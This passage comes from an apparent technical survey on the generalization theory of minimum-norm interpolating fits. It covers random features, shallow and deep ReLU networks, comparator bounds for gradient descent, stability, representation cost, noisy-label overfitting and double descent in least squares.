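When training also changes the first layer, the minimum-norm fit has no formula. The proof for two-layer ReLU networks therefore relies on constructing another exact fit, whose norm the minimum-norm fit cannot exceed. The proof uses the path norm for networks, averaged over the hidden units and with bias terms included, and the Barron norm, its counterpart for infinitely wide networks, for the true function.

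The competitor is the sum of two networks. The first has m₁ units and approximates f* with a path norm of at most 2‖f*‖. Its errors on the training points have a mean square of at most 3‖f*‖²/m₁. The second reproduces those errors exactly, and its path norm is at most ‖f*‖ when m₁ is at least 6n/λ, where λ is again the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix, this time for randomly chosen ReLUs. Together they fit the data exactly with a path norm of at most 3‖f*‖, so the minimum-norm fit also has a path norm of at most 3‖f*‖.

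For residual networks, the same construction gives a factor of 12.

| Model | Norm | Largest norm of the fit | What must be large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | l2 norm of the coefficients, scaled for width | 2‖f*‖ | Width, at least of order n² log n/λ² |
| Two-layer ReLU network | Path norm | 3‖f*‖ | Width, at least of order n² log n/λ² |
| Residual network | Weighted path norm | 12‖f*‖ | Depth, at least of order n² log n/λ² |

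In all three cases the population risk falls as (‖f*‖² + 1)/√n. For the two kinds of network, there is an extra factor of about √(log d), where d is the input dimension. To meet the depth condition with 1,000 examples, a residual network would need millions of layers, far more than is used in practice, even without a further requirement that grows with a high power of the width.

Weight decay leads to a similar ceiling without requiring an exact fit. Suppose weights w* express the true function, and let ŵ minimize L(w) + λ‖w‖², where L is the training loss and λ now stands for the strength of the penalty. Since w* has zero loss,

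L(ŵ) + λ‖ŵ‖² ≤ λ‖w*‖².

So ŵ has norm at most ‖w*‖ and training loss at most λ‖w*‖². Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, studied the limit of this problem for two-layer ReLU networks as the sample size n and the width m grow. If λ shrinks to zero more slowly than both 1/m and (log n)/√n, the minimizers approach functions that have the smallest norm among those that agree with f* wherever data can occur.

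### Label noise removes the ceiling

If the labels are yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ with random errors εᵢ, the true function no longer fits the training data exactly, so it can't serve as the comparator. An exact fit must also reproduce the errors, which requires a larger norm.

In the formula from the random-feature proof, independent errors with mean zero and variance σ² add σ² times the sum of the reciprocal eigenvalues of K to the expected squared norm. The eigenvalues average at most 1, so their reciprocals average at least 1, and the errors add at least σ²n. With σ² = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the squared norm is at least 100 on average. Dividing this lower bound by √n gives 1, and the ratio grows with more data instead of shrinking.

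The bound therefore becomes useless, but the fit may still predict well. E and colleagues expect their results to deteriorate under noise, but cite work on kernel regression in which fitting noisy labels did little harm when the inputs had many dimensions. Proving that such a fit predicts well requires other methods, because a bound on the norm is no longer enough.

### Gradient descent and every comparator at once

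The optimization argument starts from gradient descent, which repeats the step

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient of the training loss L at wₜ and η is the step size. Suppose L is convex, so that it never falls below any of its tangent planes. Suppose also that it is smooth, meaning that moving from one point to another changes the gradient by at most M times the distance between them. If η ≤ 1/M, then after T steps

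L(w_T) ≤ L(u) + ‖u − w₀‖²/(2ηT)

for every weight vector u. The algorithm never uses u. It runs once, and the inequality holds for all comparators at the same time, so a theorist can choose the most favourable one afterwards.

The derivation needs two standard inequalities, which Davenport and Romberg (2026) set out in lecture notes on gradient descent. Smoothness gives an upper bound on the loss after a step, and with η ≤ 1/M it becomes

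L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

Convexity bounds the loss at wₜ by the loss at any other point:

L(wₜ) ≤ L(u) + gₜ·(wₜ − u).

Adding the two gives

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(u) + gₜ·(wₜ − u) − (η/2)‖gₜ‖².

Now expand the squared distance from the new weights to u:

‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖² = ‖wₜ − u‖² − 2ηgₜ·(wₜ − u) + η²‖gₜ‖².

The last two terms are −2η times the expression that follows L(u) in the inequality above. Substituting gives

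L(wₜ₊₁) − L(u) ≤ (‖wₜ − u‖² − ‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η).

Adding this up over T steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, so the T differences on the left sum to at most ‖w₀ − u‖²/(2η). The loss never rises during training, so L(w_T) is at most the average of the T losses, and dividing by T gives the result.

If u is an exact fit, then L(u) = 0 and the bound is ‖u − w₀‖²/(2ηT). This is smallest when u is the exact fit nearest the starting point w₀. When training starts at zero, the distance from w₀ to u is the norm of u, so the nearest exact fit is the minimum-norm one.

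In the example, L(w) = ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² and M = 5. Gradient descent starts at zero, where the loss is 12.5, and takes ten steps with η = 0.1, so 2ηT = 2. The comparator (5, 0) has squared norm 25 and gives a bound of 12.5, which is no better than the starting loss. The comparator (1, 2) has squared norm 5 and gives a bound of 2.5. Both bounds are true but very loose, since the actual loss after ten steps is about 0.00001. The general argument does not use the fact that each step halves the error in this example.

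The same inequality also limits how far the weights move. When u is an exact fit, the left side is never negative, so no step increases the distance to u. The weights therefore stay within 2‖u − w₀‖ of the start. If training starts from zero and u is the smallest-norm exact fit, every iterate lies in a ball around zero with radius 2‖u‖, and a complexity bound can use that radius.

### Comparators that do not fit exactly

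A comparator that doesn't fit the data exactly can give a smaller bound than one that does. After two steps in the same example, 2ηT = 0.4, and the exact fit (1, 2) gives a bound of 5/0.4 = 12.5. The vector (0.5, 1) has a loss of 3.125 and a squared norm of 1.25, which contributes 1.25/0.4 = 3.125, so its bound is 6.25. Trading some loss for a shorter distance is worthwhile when training is short or an exact fit is far away. With noisy labels, the true function is often the better comparator, because its loss stays near the noise level while the norm of an exact fit keeps growing with the sample size.

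Under logistic loss, the usual loss for two-class classification, no exact fit exists. With labels of +1 and −1, the loss on one example is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)), which is positive for every finite w. If some w classifies all the training data correctly, scaling up w brings the loss closer to zero, but the loss never reaches zero. A proof in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) contains an example of this in which one weight starts at zero and increases without limit.

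A family of comparators takes the place of the missing minimizer, with one for each target loss. Suppose a vector v of length 1 separates the classes with margin γ, so that y v·x ≥ γ on every training example. Then the vector

u = (ln(1/ε)/γ) v

has a loss of at most ε and a norm of ln(1/ε)/γ. Choosing ε = 1/T gives

L(w_T) ≤ 1/T + (ln T)²/(2ηγ²T).

The comparator's norm grows slowly as training continues. With γ = 0.1, it is 69 for 1,000 steps and 138 for a million. The best direction v is the one with the largest margin, which is also the direction of the smallest vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its own class. So a small norm is still preferred, but the vector must meet a required margin instead of fitting the data exactly.

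### Shallow networks and stability

A network's training loss is not convex in its weights, and a bound on training loss alone does not bound the loss on new data. Work on shallow networks addresses the second problem with algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced by a fresh one. If one model is trained on the original set and another on the set with example i replaced, the fresh example is new data for the first model and training data for the second. The first model's loss on the fresh example minus the second's, averaged over all i and over random samples, equals the expected generalization gap. If replacing an example hardly changes the model, the gap is small.

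For kernel models, Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020) showed in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution* that the exact fit with the smallest norm minimizes a bound on instability, meaning the fit's sensitivity to changes in the training data.

*Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks* (Richards and Kuzborskij, 2021) extends the comparator argument to networks with one hidden layer of m units. Richards and Kuzborskij fix the output weights at ±1/√m, train the hidden layer on squared loss, and require a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, which excludes ReLU. The loss can then curve downwards, but only by an amount of order 1/√m, so it is nearly convex when the network is wide. Their version of the inequality, for the average training loss over T steps, has two extra terms, both divided by √m. One grows with the cube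 of the distance to the comparator and the other with (ηT)^(3/2). If m is at least of order (ηT)⁵, the second term is at most of order 1/(ηT).

They also show that the expected gap is at most of order ηT/n times this bound on the training loss, as long as ηT is no larger than n. If the comparator is the exact fit Ŵ nearest the starting weights W₀, the bound is of order ‖Ŵ − W₀‖²/(ηT). The factors of ηT cancel, which leaves a gap of order

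‖Ŵ − W₀‖²/n.

Networks usually start from random weights, so the norm here is the distance from those weights, not from zero. Researchers had earlier obtained a similar result with the neural tangent kernel, which treats a very wide network as a linear function of the changes in its weights. Richards and Kuzborskij recover that result by choosing the minimum-norm fit of the linear approximation as their comparator. Their bound allows any network as the comparator, so it can be smaller.

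For noisy labels, they use the network W* with the lowest population risk, assume that this risk equals the noise level σ², and stop training early. With a constant step size and T = n^α steps, the expected risk is at most

(1 + C/n^(1−α)) × (σ² + c‖W* − W₀‖²/n^α),

where C and c are constants. For any α between 0 and 1 this tends to σ², the best possible value. Longer training reduces the second term but increases the effect of the noise, and α = ½ balances the two, with an excess risk of order 1/√n. But the guarantee depends on stopping early, and a network that stops early need not fit its data exactly. It therefore explains why early stopping copes with noise, and leaves open why a network that has memorized noisy labels might predict well.

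Lei, Jin and Ying (2022), in *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks*, reduced the required width to (ηT)³. Their comparator minimizes the population risk plus ‖W − W₀‖²/(ηT), so it doesn't depend on the sample. The reduction comes from a sharper estimate of how far two runs drift apart when their training sets differ in one example. After t steps, the older estimate was of order √(ηt), and theirs is of order (ηt)^(3/2)/n. Ignoring constants, these are 10 and 0.1 for n = 10,000 and ηt = 100.

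When the best network has a bounded norm, Lei and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order 1/√n, or 1/n if that network has zero risk. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example per step, has the same guarantees but needs only on the order of n gradient computations. Full gradient descent needs on the order of n^(3/2) for the slower rate and n² for the faster one.

Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, treated logistic loss. They noticed that the downward curvature of the training loss is at most proportional to the loss itself, so the problem becomes more nearly convex as training proceeds. For any sufficiently distant comparator u, and a width of at least order ‖u − w₀‖⁴, they prove that

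L(w_T) ≤ 2L(u) + 5‖u − w₀‖²/(2ηT),

and that the weights never move further than 4‖u − w₀‖ from the start. Apart from the constants, these are the two facts from the convex case. If the linear approximation at the start separates the classes with margin γ, a comparator with loss ε exists at a distance of order log(1/ε)/γ. The required width then grows only as the fourth power of log T.

| Result | Loss | Required width, up to constants | Expected risk in favourable cases |
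|---|---|---|---|
| Richards and Kuzborskij | Squared | (ηT)⁵ | Distance²/n without noise |
| Lei and colleagues | Squared | (ηT)³ | 1/n without noise, 1/√n above the best with noise |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Logistic | (log T)⁴/γ⁴ | 1/(γ²n), up to logarithms |

The width conditions confine these theorems to short training or very wide networks. With 10,000 hidden units, and ignoring constants, ηT can be at most about 6 in the first result and 22 in the second. Taheri and Thrampoulidis avoid this limit, but the margin γ can be tiny. In their example, the label is the exclusive-or of two of the d input coordinates. They prove a margin of 1/(800d) for a smooth version of the ReLU. With d = 10, γ is 1/8,000 and the factor 1/γ⁴ alone is about 4 × 10¹⁵.

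Their condition also limits how much each unit can learn. If the total squared movement of the weights is at most of order √m, the average over m units is at most of order 1/√m, so the theorem applies to networks whose hidden units each stay close to their random starts.

### Deep ReLU networks

None of these three results applies to deep networks or to ReLUs. In *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, El Harzli, Nam and colleagues assume an oracle that returns an exact fit with the smallest possible l2 norm of all the weights, which leaves training out of the analysis. They study what happens when one training example changes. The networks have ℓ layers, no bias terms and a single output, and the labels are +1 and −1.

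Their comparator is a teacher, a hypothetical network of the same architecture that fits the data and whose layers all have Frobenius norm at most B. The teacher's total squared norm over its ℓ layers is at most ℓB², and the minimum-norm network's total can't be larger. At the minimum, all layers have the same norm, because otherwise rescaling them could lower the total without changing the function. So every layer of the minimum-norm network also has Frobenius norm at most B. As before, the true function sets this bound if B stays fixed while the training set grows, which requires data without much noise.

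The ceiling isn't enough to establish stability. Two calls to the oracle on nearly identical training sets could return completely different weights, so the proof has to compare outputs. It uses a layer k that is close to rank one. Such a layer passes on little more than a single number, the size of its input along the one direction it stretches strongly. El Harzli and colleagues call the part of the network that computes this number a sub-network.

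Scaling the input of a ReLU network by a positive factor scales its output equally, so after a layer of exactly rank one, the rest of the network can only multiply the sub-network's value by one constant if it is positive and another if it is negative. The exact fit then determines the constant, since the constant times the sub-network's value at a training example must equal that example's label. The small norm also keeps the sub-network's values on the training set away from zero, because layers with norms of at most B cannot amplify a tiny number into a label of size 1.

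The theorem assumes that replacing one example usually changes the sub-network's output by at most ε, and that layer k has a stable rank of at most 1 + aε. Stable rank here means the Frobenius norm divided by the spectral norm, which is 1 for a matrix of rank one. For large enough samples, the output of the whole network then usually changes by at most a constant times

(1 + B^(2ℓ−k+1) + aB^(3ℓ−k+1)) ε.

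With B = 2, eight layers and k = 7, the first power is 1,024 and the second is 262,144. The result has the same weakness as the norm bounds for deep networks, because a product over layers multiplies the sub-network's stability.

El Harzli and colleagues also construct an example in which the sub-network is perfectly stable but the whole network isn't. The network has three layers of width two and is trained on two points: (½, 0) with label +1, and (0, 1/10) with label −1. For inputs with nonnegative coordinates, a minimum-norm fit computes 2x₁ − 10x₂. Replacing (½, 0) with (¼, 0), still labeled +1, changes the fit to 4x₁ − 10x₂ and raises the output at (½, 0) from 1 to 2. The sub-network doesn't change, because the second layer stretches the second coordinate most and the sub-network therefore depends only on x₂. The change is in the first coordinate, which a rank-one layer would have removed.

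The example proves that a small norm and a stable sub-network do not guarantee stability, but the instability is mild. The predicted class at (½, 0) stays the same. The data distribution also contains only three distinct points, so a larger sample would almost always include each of them several times, and replacing one example would then change nothing.

The positive theorem needs two conditions that the norm alone does not guarantee. El Harzli and colleagues call the existence of a stable sub-network an open question. An existing theorem guarantees a nearly rank-one layer at the minimum norm, but only in very deep networks. For a three-layer teacher with B = 2, a stable rank of 1.1 requires about 22 layers. At that depth, the first power of B that appears in the stability bound is at least 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

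Their experiments are more encouraging. They trained eight-layer networks with weight decay on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, with the ten classes merged into two. With more training data, the sub-networks became more stable at about the same rate as the full networks. The stable rank of the layers also fell. However, the networks were small, the tasks were easy, and weight decay only approximates the oracle.

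### A comparator that training never reaches

If training ends at an exact fit other than the smallest-norm one, a proof can still bound the training loss, but the limit on the norm no longer applies. In the example with two weights, suppose gradient descent starts at (100, −50) instead of zero. The prediction for the training input is still 0, and the nearest exact fit is (101, −48), at a squared distance of 5. The bound on the training loss is therefore the same as for a run from zero, and training succeeds just as quickly. But the final squared norm is 12,505, far above the limit of 25 given by the true weights (5, 0). For the new input (1, 0), the trained model predicts 101, while the true answer is 5.

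The optimization bound holds for every comparator, including ones that training never approaches. The statistical bound applies only to the minimum-norm fit and other fits of similar norm. Park and colleagues make the same distinction for networks. Their theorem describes global minimizers of the penalized loss, but training is not guaranteed to find one. They also base their argument for the minimum-norm fit only on an upper bound on the error, so another fit could generalize better.

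The same proof works even if training does not reach the minimum norm exactly. If the trained model fits the data with c times the norm of the true function, the proof uses a larger ball, and the bound on squared loss grows by about c². Since the bound falls as 1/√n, a model with twice the norm of the true function needs about 16 times as many examples for the same guarantee.

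## Which functions a small-norm network computes

The guarantees for minimum-norm fits depend on the norm of the true function, so they help only if the functions behind real data have small norms. Many different weights, with different norms, can compute the same function, so a function's norm is measured by its representation cost, the smallest parameter norm with which a given architecture can express it. A minimum-norm exact fit is then an exact fit with the lowest representation cost.

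### How squared weights become an l1 penalty

Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no limit on its width. They measure the weights by half the sum of their squares, which is the quantity that weight decay penalizes. A hidden unit aσ(w·x + b) contributes (a² + ‖w‖²)/2. The bias b, which shifts the point where the unit switches on, is free. Since (|a| − ‖w‖)² is never negative,

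(a² + ‖w‖²)/2 ≥ |a|‖w‖,

with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. Rescaling a unit, which leaves the function unchanged, can always make the two sides equal. For example, halving an incoming weight of 8 (and the bias) and doubling an outgoing weight of 2 lowers the contribution from 34 to 16, which is 8 × 2.

The cheapest version of a network therefore costs

|a₁|‖w₁‖ + … + |aₕ|‖wₕ‖.

This is an l1 norm, with one entry for the strength of each neuron, so a penalty on squared weights acts like an l1 penalty on neurons and tends to leave few distinct neurons in use. Splitting a neuron into two identical halves doesn't change the total, so a wider network can compute the same function with the same norm. Savarese and colleagues also point out that some minimum-norm fit to n examples needs at most n + 1 hidden units, so making the network wider than that cannot lower the minimum.

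### Functions of one input

For functions of a single input, the smallest norm needed to represent a function f has an exact formula. We can rescale every unit so that its incoming weight is 1 or −1. A unit aσ(x − t) is flat to the left of t and has slope a to the right, while a unit aσ(t − x) has slope −a to the left and is flat to the right. In both cases the slope changes by a at the kink t, so the sum |a₁| + … + |aₕ| is at least the total absolute change in slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx. If f is made of straight pieces, this integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope at its kinks.

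The slopes at the two ends give another lower limit. Only units of the first type contribute to the slope at the far right, and only units of the second type contribute at the far left. So f′(−∞) + f′(+∞) is the sum of a over the first type minus the sum over the second, and its absolute value cannot exceed |a₁| + … + |aₕ|. Savarese and colleagues prove that the cost equals the larger of the two limits:

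R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)|dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

Three simple functions illustrate the formula.

| Function | Total change in slope | Sum of end slopes | Cost | A cheapest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | σ(x) |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 2 | σ(x) + σ(−x) |
| x | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | σ(x) − σ(−x) |

The straight line has a minimum norm of 2 although it has no kinks, because a ReLU network needs two units to produce it. Many papers remove this complication by adding an unpenalized linear term, called a skip connection, to the network. The minimum norm is then ∫|f″(x)|dx.

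Savarese and colleagues show that connecting neighbouring data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes beyond the outermost points, gives a minimum-norm fit. This fit is usually not the only one. For example, every exact fit to the four points (−2, 2), (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2) must have an average slope of −1 between the first two points and of 1 between the last two, so the slope must change by at least 2. A fit that makes this change gradually has no larger norm than one that makes it at a single kink.

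Park and colleagues describe all the minimum-norm fits for convex data that first fall and then rise, as these do. These fits are the convex functions that pass through every point and are straight lines before the second point and after the second-last point. For the four points above, the fit between −1 and 1 can therefore be any curve that joins the outer lines and keeps the whole function convex, so its prediction at 0 can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

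Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units, using very light weight decay. Both networks reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but computed different functions.

### What changes when biases count

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, include the biases in the norm and allow a free linear term. A unit with incoming weight w and bias b has its kink at t = −b/w, and its cheapest version costs

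|a|√(w² + b²) = |a||w|√(1 + t²).

The factor |a||w| is the change in slope, so a kink now costs more the further it is from zero. For the whole function,

R(f) = ∫√(1 + x²) |f″(x)|dx.

This breaks the tie between the fits to the four points.

| Fit between −1 and 1 | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalized biases | Prediction at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line at height 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 1 |
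| Parabola (x² + 1)/2 | 2 | 2.30 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of x | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The absolute value has one kink instead of two. More generally, two kinks that bend the function in the same direction can merge into one at their weighted average position if no data point lies between them. Merging them lowers the norm because √(1 + t²) is convex.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that the minimum-norm fit is then unique. It also has the fewest kinks of any exact fit, unless the line connecting the data points bends in the same direction over six or more consecutive points, in which case the fit can have more kinks than necessary.

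Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden units on a small dataset, with and without a penalty on the biases. With penalized biases, the trained function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. With unpenalized biases, the kinks were scattered and part of the curve was almost smooth. When the initial weights were small, the function had few kinks whether or not the biases were penalized, which they attribute to the training algorithm keeping the biases small even without a penalty. They suspect that sparsity helps networks generalize, but say that the benefit "remains unclear", since most generalization bounds depend on the norm and not on the number of units.

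### The Barron norm and several inputs

The Barron norm extends representation cost to infinitely wide networks with any number of inputs. E and colleagues write a function as an average over hidden units,

f(x) = E[a(w)σ(w·x̃)],

where x̃ is the input with an extra 1 appended, so that w includes the bias. The weights w come from a probability distribution π, and each w has l1 norm 1. The Barron norm is the smallest possible average of |a(w)| over all choices of a and π that produce f. The freedom to choose π separates this norm from that of a random feature model, which fixes π before seeing any data. A function has a finite Barron norm if it belongs to the function space of a random feature model for at least one π.

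Definitions differ between papers. Park and colleagues use the name for the version with squared weights and free biases, which equals ∫|f″(x)|dx for most functions of one input.

Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the formula for several inputs, with free biases and a free linear term. Each ReLU unit folds the function along a hyperplane w·x = b, where w has length 1. To find how much folding f requires along each hyperplane, they use the Radon transform Rf(w, b), which is the integral of f over that hyperplane. Medical scanners reconstruct images from the same kind of data. For smooth functions that decay fast enough and an odd number d of inputs,

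‖f‖_R = c_d ∫∫ |∂^(d+1) Rf(w, b)/∂b^(d+1)| dw db,

where c_d = 1/(2(2π)^(d−1)). With d = 1 the hyperplanes are points, and the formula reduces to ∫|f″(x)|dx.

The number of derivatives needed to guarantee a finite norm grows with the number of inputs, d. Narrow spikes require a large norm. Shrinking a bump to a fraction ε of its width, at the same height, multiplies the required norm by 1/ε. In three dimensions, the bump (1 − ‖x‖²)², set to zero outside the unit ball, requires a norm of about 46, so a version a tenth as wide requires about 460. Ongie and colleagues consider this desirable, because otherwise the minimum-norm fit could consist of a separate thin spike at each data point.

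Whether a function has a small norm depends on the architecture, and some simple functions have infinite norm for two-layer networks. One is the two-dimensional pyramid σ(1 − |x₁| − |x₂|), which two-layer networks with bounded weight norm cannot approximate arbitrarily well, however wide they are. A three-layer network computes it exactly by forming |x₁| and |x₂| in the first hidden layer and applying one more ReLU in the second.

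Ongie and colleagues also prove that no kernel method has the same norm. A kernel norm must satisfy the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Two ReLU units with different directions each have norm 1, while their sum and difference each have norm 2, so the left side is 8 and the right side is 4.

Minimum-norm fits are harder to describe when the network has several inputs. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the $\mathcal{R}$-norm inductive bias*, credit Parhi and Nowak (2021) with proving that an infinitely wide network can always represent a function with the minimum norm. Ardeshir and colleagues add that some finite network is always a minimum-norm fit to the data. With n examples and d inputs, it needs at most n − d − 1 hidden units besides the linear term, or none if this number is negative.

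A function that varies in only one direction has the same minimum norm as the corresponding function of one input. Irrelevant inputs therefore don't increase this norm, which is one reason to expect small-norm networks to do well when only a few directions matter.

### Why depth favours low rank

Adding layers changes the penalty even in a linear network, which has no ReLUs. Suppose L layers multiply together to give a matrix A with singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. To stretch one direction by s, each layer can stretch it by s^(1/L), which adds s^(2/L) to that layer's squared Frobenius norm. The smallest average squared norm per layer is therefore

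s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …

With one layer, this is the sum of the squared singular values. With two, it is the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, as Savarese and colleagues note. As the number of layers L grows, every nonzero term approaches 1, so the sum approaches the rank of A.

The depth of a linear network affects which matrices it can represent with small weights. For example, one matrix might have singular values 4 and 0, and another 1 and 1. We can measure each by the minimum squared weight norm needed to represent it, divided by the number of layers. With two layers, this is 4 for the first matrix and 2 for the second. With four layers, it is 2 for both. With ten layers, it is about 1.3 for the first and still 2 for the second, so the lower-rank matrix now has the smaller norm. In a deep network, an extra nonzero singular value adds substantially to the norm even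 if it is small. If the network has one output, its matrix A has at most one nonzero singular value, so depth does not change which linear function has the smallest norm.

A similar argument works for deep ReLU networks without biases. Suppose a network with k layers, each of Frobenius norm B, fits labels of 0 and 1. Its output is a single nonnegative number, so adding L − k layers that pass it on unchanged gives an L-layer network that also fits. Rescaling the layers to equal norm gives each a norm of B^(k/L). The minimum-norm L-layer network also has equal norms in all layers, so each is at most B^(k/L).

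If the inputs have length at most 1, a network can output a label of 1 only if the product of its layers' spectral norms is at least 1. So at least one of the L layers has a spectral norm of at least 1, and its Frobenius norm is at most B^(k/L) times its spectral norm. For B = 2 and k = 3, this ratio, the stable rank, is at most 1.41 with six layers. It approaches 1 as L grows, so the layer becomes nearly rank-one, as *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* requires.

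Timor, Vardi and Shamir proved theorems of this kind for ReLU networks in 2022. In the same year, Jacot proved that as depth grows, the minimum squared parameter norm needed to represent a function, divided by the number of layers, approaches a notion of rank for nonlinear functions. This rank is related to the smallest number of internal variables that can carry all the information the function needs. Low rank should help when the answer depends on a few combinations of the inputs, but the norm argument does not establish that real data have this structure.

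### Noisy data with one input

Even when each input is a single number, a minimum-norm fit can predict badly if the labels are noisy. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (Joshi, Vardi and Srebro, 2023) studies the minimum-norm exact fit, with penalized biases and an unpenalized linear term, as the number of examples grows. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each label is the value of a true function with bounded slope plus random noise. Overfitting is benign if the error on new data approaches the best possible value, as it does in some linear models. It is tempered if the error stays within a constant factor of the noise level, and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

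Connecting the dots gives tempered overfitting because the line stays within the range of the two neighbouring labels. The minimum-norm fit sometimes goes outside that range. Suppose the inputs 0.40, 0.41, 0.51 and 0.52 have labels 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the labels on either side are also 0. Connecting the dots gives a flat line at height 1 between the middle two points. The minimum-norm fit merges the two kinks at the ends of this line into one, as with the absolute value above, by extending the steep lines from both sides until they meet at 0.46, at a height of 6.

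The height of such a spike is proportional to the gap it spans divided by the larger of the two neighbouring gaps, so a spike is very tall only when both neighbouring gaps are unusually small. The probability that both are at most a small fraction δ of the typical gap is of order δ², and the spike can then reach a height of order 1/δ. If error is measured as the average of |f(x) − y|^p, where p = 1 gives absolute error and p = 2 gives squared error, tall spikes are rare enough for their average contribution to stay finite when p is below 2, but the average diverges at p = 2.

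For p from 1 up to but not including 2, Joshi and colleagues prove that the L_p error is, with high probability, at most a constant times 1/(2 − p) times the noise level. For Gaussian noise, they also prove a matching lower bound and show that overfitting is catastrophic for every p ≥ 2. The same fit can therefore be tempered when measured by absolute error (p = 1) but catastrophic when measured by squared error (p = 2).

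The verdict also depends on other details of the setting:

- Averaged over all possible training sets, even the absolute error is infinite. The fit extends the line through the first two points to the edge of the interval, and this line can be extremely steep if the two points nearly coincide.
- If the inputs are evenly spaced, overfitting is tempered for every p, since there are no unusually small gaps.
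- If biases are free, the spiky fit and a connect-the-dots fit both have the minimum norm. With high probability, overfitting is catastrophic for the first and tempered for the second under squared error.

The last case is a problem for any explanation based on the norm alone, because two fits with the same norm can have very different test errors. Joshi and colleagues point out that, under mild assumptions, balancing training error against the norm instead of fitting the noise exactly lowers the test error to the best possible value.

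Overfitting does less harm in classification, because only the sign of the output matters, not the height of a spike. In 2023, Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir studied two-layer networks on data with one true class and some flipped labels. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that overfitting was tempered with one input and benign when the number of inputs was at least of order n² log n.

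Karhadkar and colleagues study regression with a fixed number d of inputs, using a Sobolev norm, which directly measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to order k. They prove that every exact fit whose norm is within a constant factor γ of the minimum has excess error above some positive constant, however many examples there are. The theorem requires kp to lie between d and 1.5d, where p here is the power used in the norm.

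The proof places a separate bump at each data point. This fits the data exactly, so it gives an upper bound on the minimum norm. A fit whose norm is at most γ times this bound cannot change quickly enough to confine its errors to the noisy points, so it must also be wrong in a region around many of them. Allowing a larger norm weakens the lower bound. With d = 3, p = 2 and k = 2, doubling γ divides it by 64. The theorem rules out benign overfitting for these norms, but it does not cover the network cost ∫|f″(x)|dx, for which d = 1, p = 1 and k = 2.

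### Parity data without noise

Even without noise, a minimum-norm fit can also need far more examples than necessary. Ardeshir and colleagues consider inputs with d coordinates, each 1 or −1, and label each input with the product of its coordinates. This parity function depends only on the sum of the coordinates, so a zigzag function that varies in only one direction fits every possible input. The minimum-norm fit need not be a function of this kind.

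A different construction has a smaller norm. For each direction whose entries are all 1 or −1, it uses a narrow bump that gives the right label to inputs perpendicular to that direction and zero to the rest. Averaging these bumps over all such directions and scaling up the result fits every input. The zigzag has a norm of order d^(3/2), while the average has a norm of order d. For d = 100, the zigzag's norm is about 2,000 and the average's is at most about 500. The minimum-norm fit therefore varies in many directions, although a function that varies in only one can also fit the data.

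With a random sample of n inputs, Ardeshir and colleagues prove that minimum-norm fits do little better than always predicting zero if n is much smaller than d²/√(log d). They compare two norms:

1. Any function that correlates noticeably with parity over all inputs has a norm of at least order d.
2. With probability at least one half, some exact fit to the sample has a norm of at most 4n√(ln d)/d.

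When n is small enough, the second norm is far below the first, so the minimum-norm fit cannot have learned parity. With at least order d³ examples, the minimum-norm fit does learn parity, provided its outputs are limited to the range from −1 to 1. Other methods can identify the parity function from about d examples. For d = 100, ignoring constants, they need 100 examples, while the minimum-norm fit needs at least several thousand.

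The guarantee from E and colleagues still holds here, but it is weak because the norm of the parity function grows with d. Parity is an artificial task, and the theorem does not show how often real data behave like it.

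## Exact error calculations in linear and random-feature models

In a linear model, theorists can calculate the exact error of the minimum-norm fit rather than only an upper bound. The calculations also cover noisy labels, where comparing the fit with the true function gives no useful bound. The results show how closely the error follows the norm and how much it depends on the data instead.

### Double descent in least squares

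When researchers train models of increasing size on the same data, test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit the training data exactly. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the same pattern for linear regression. Each label is w*·x plus noise, where the true weights w* have squared length r² and the noise has variance s². The p coordinates of an input are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Such data are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. The excess risk is the average squared difference between the prediction and w*·x on new inputs, so it leaves out the noise in the new labels. Let n and p grow with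 a fixed ratio g = p/n. For g above 1, the minimum-norm fit has

excess risk = r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1),

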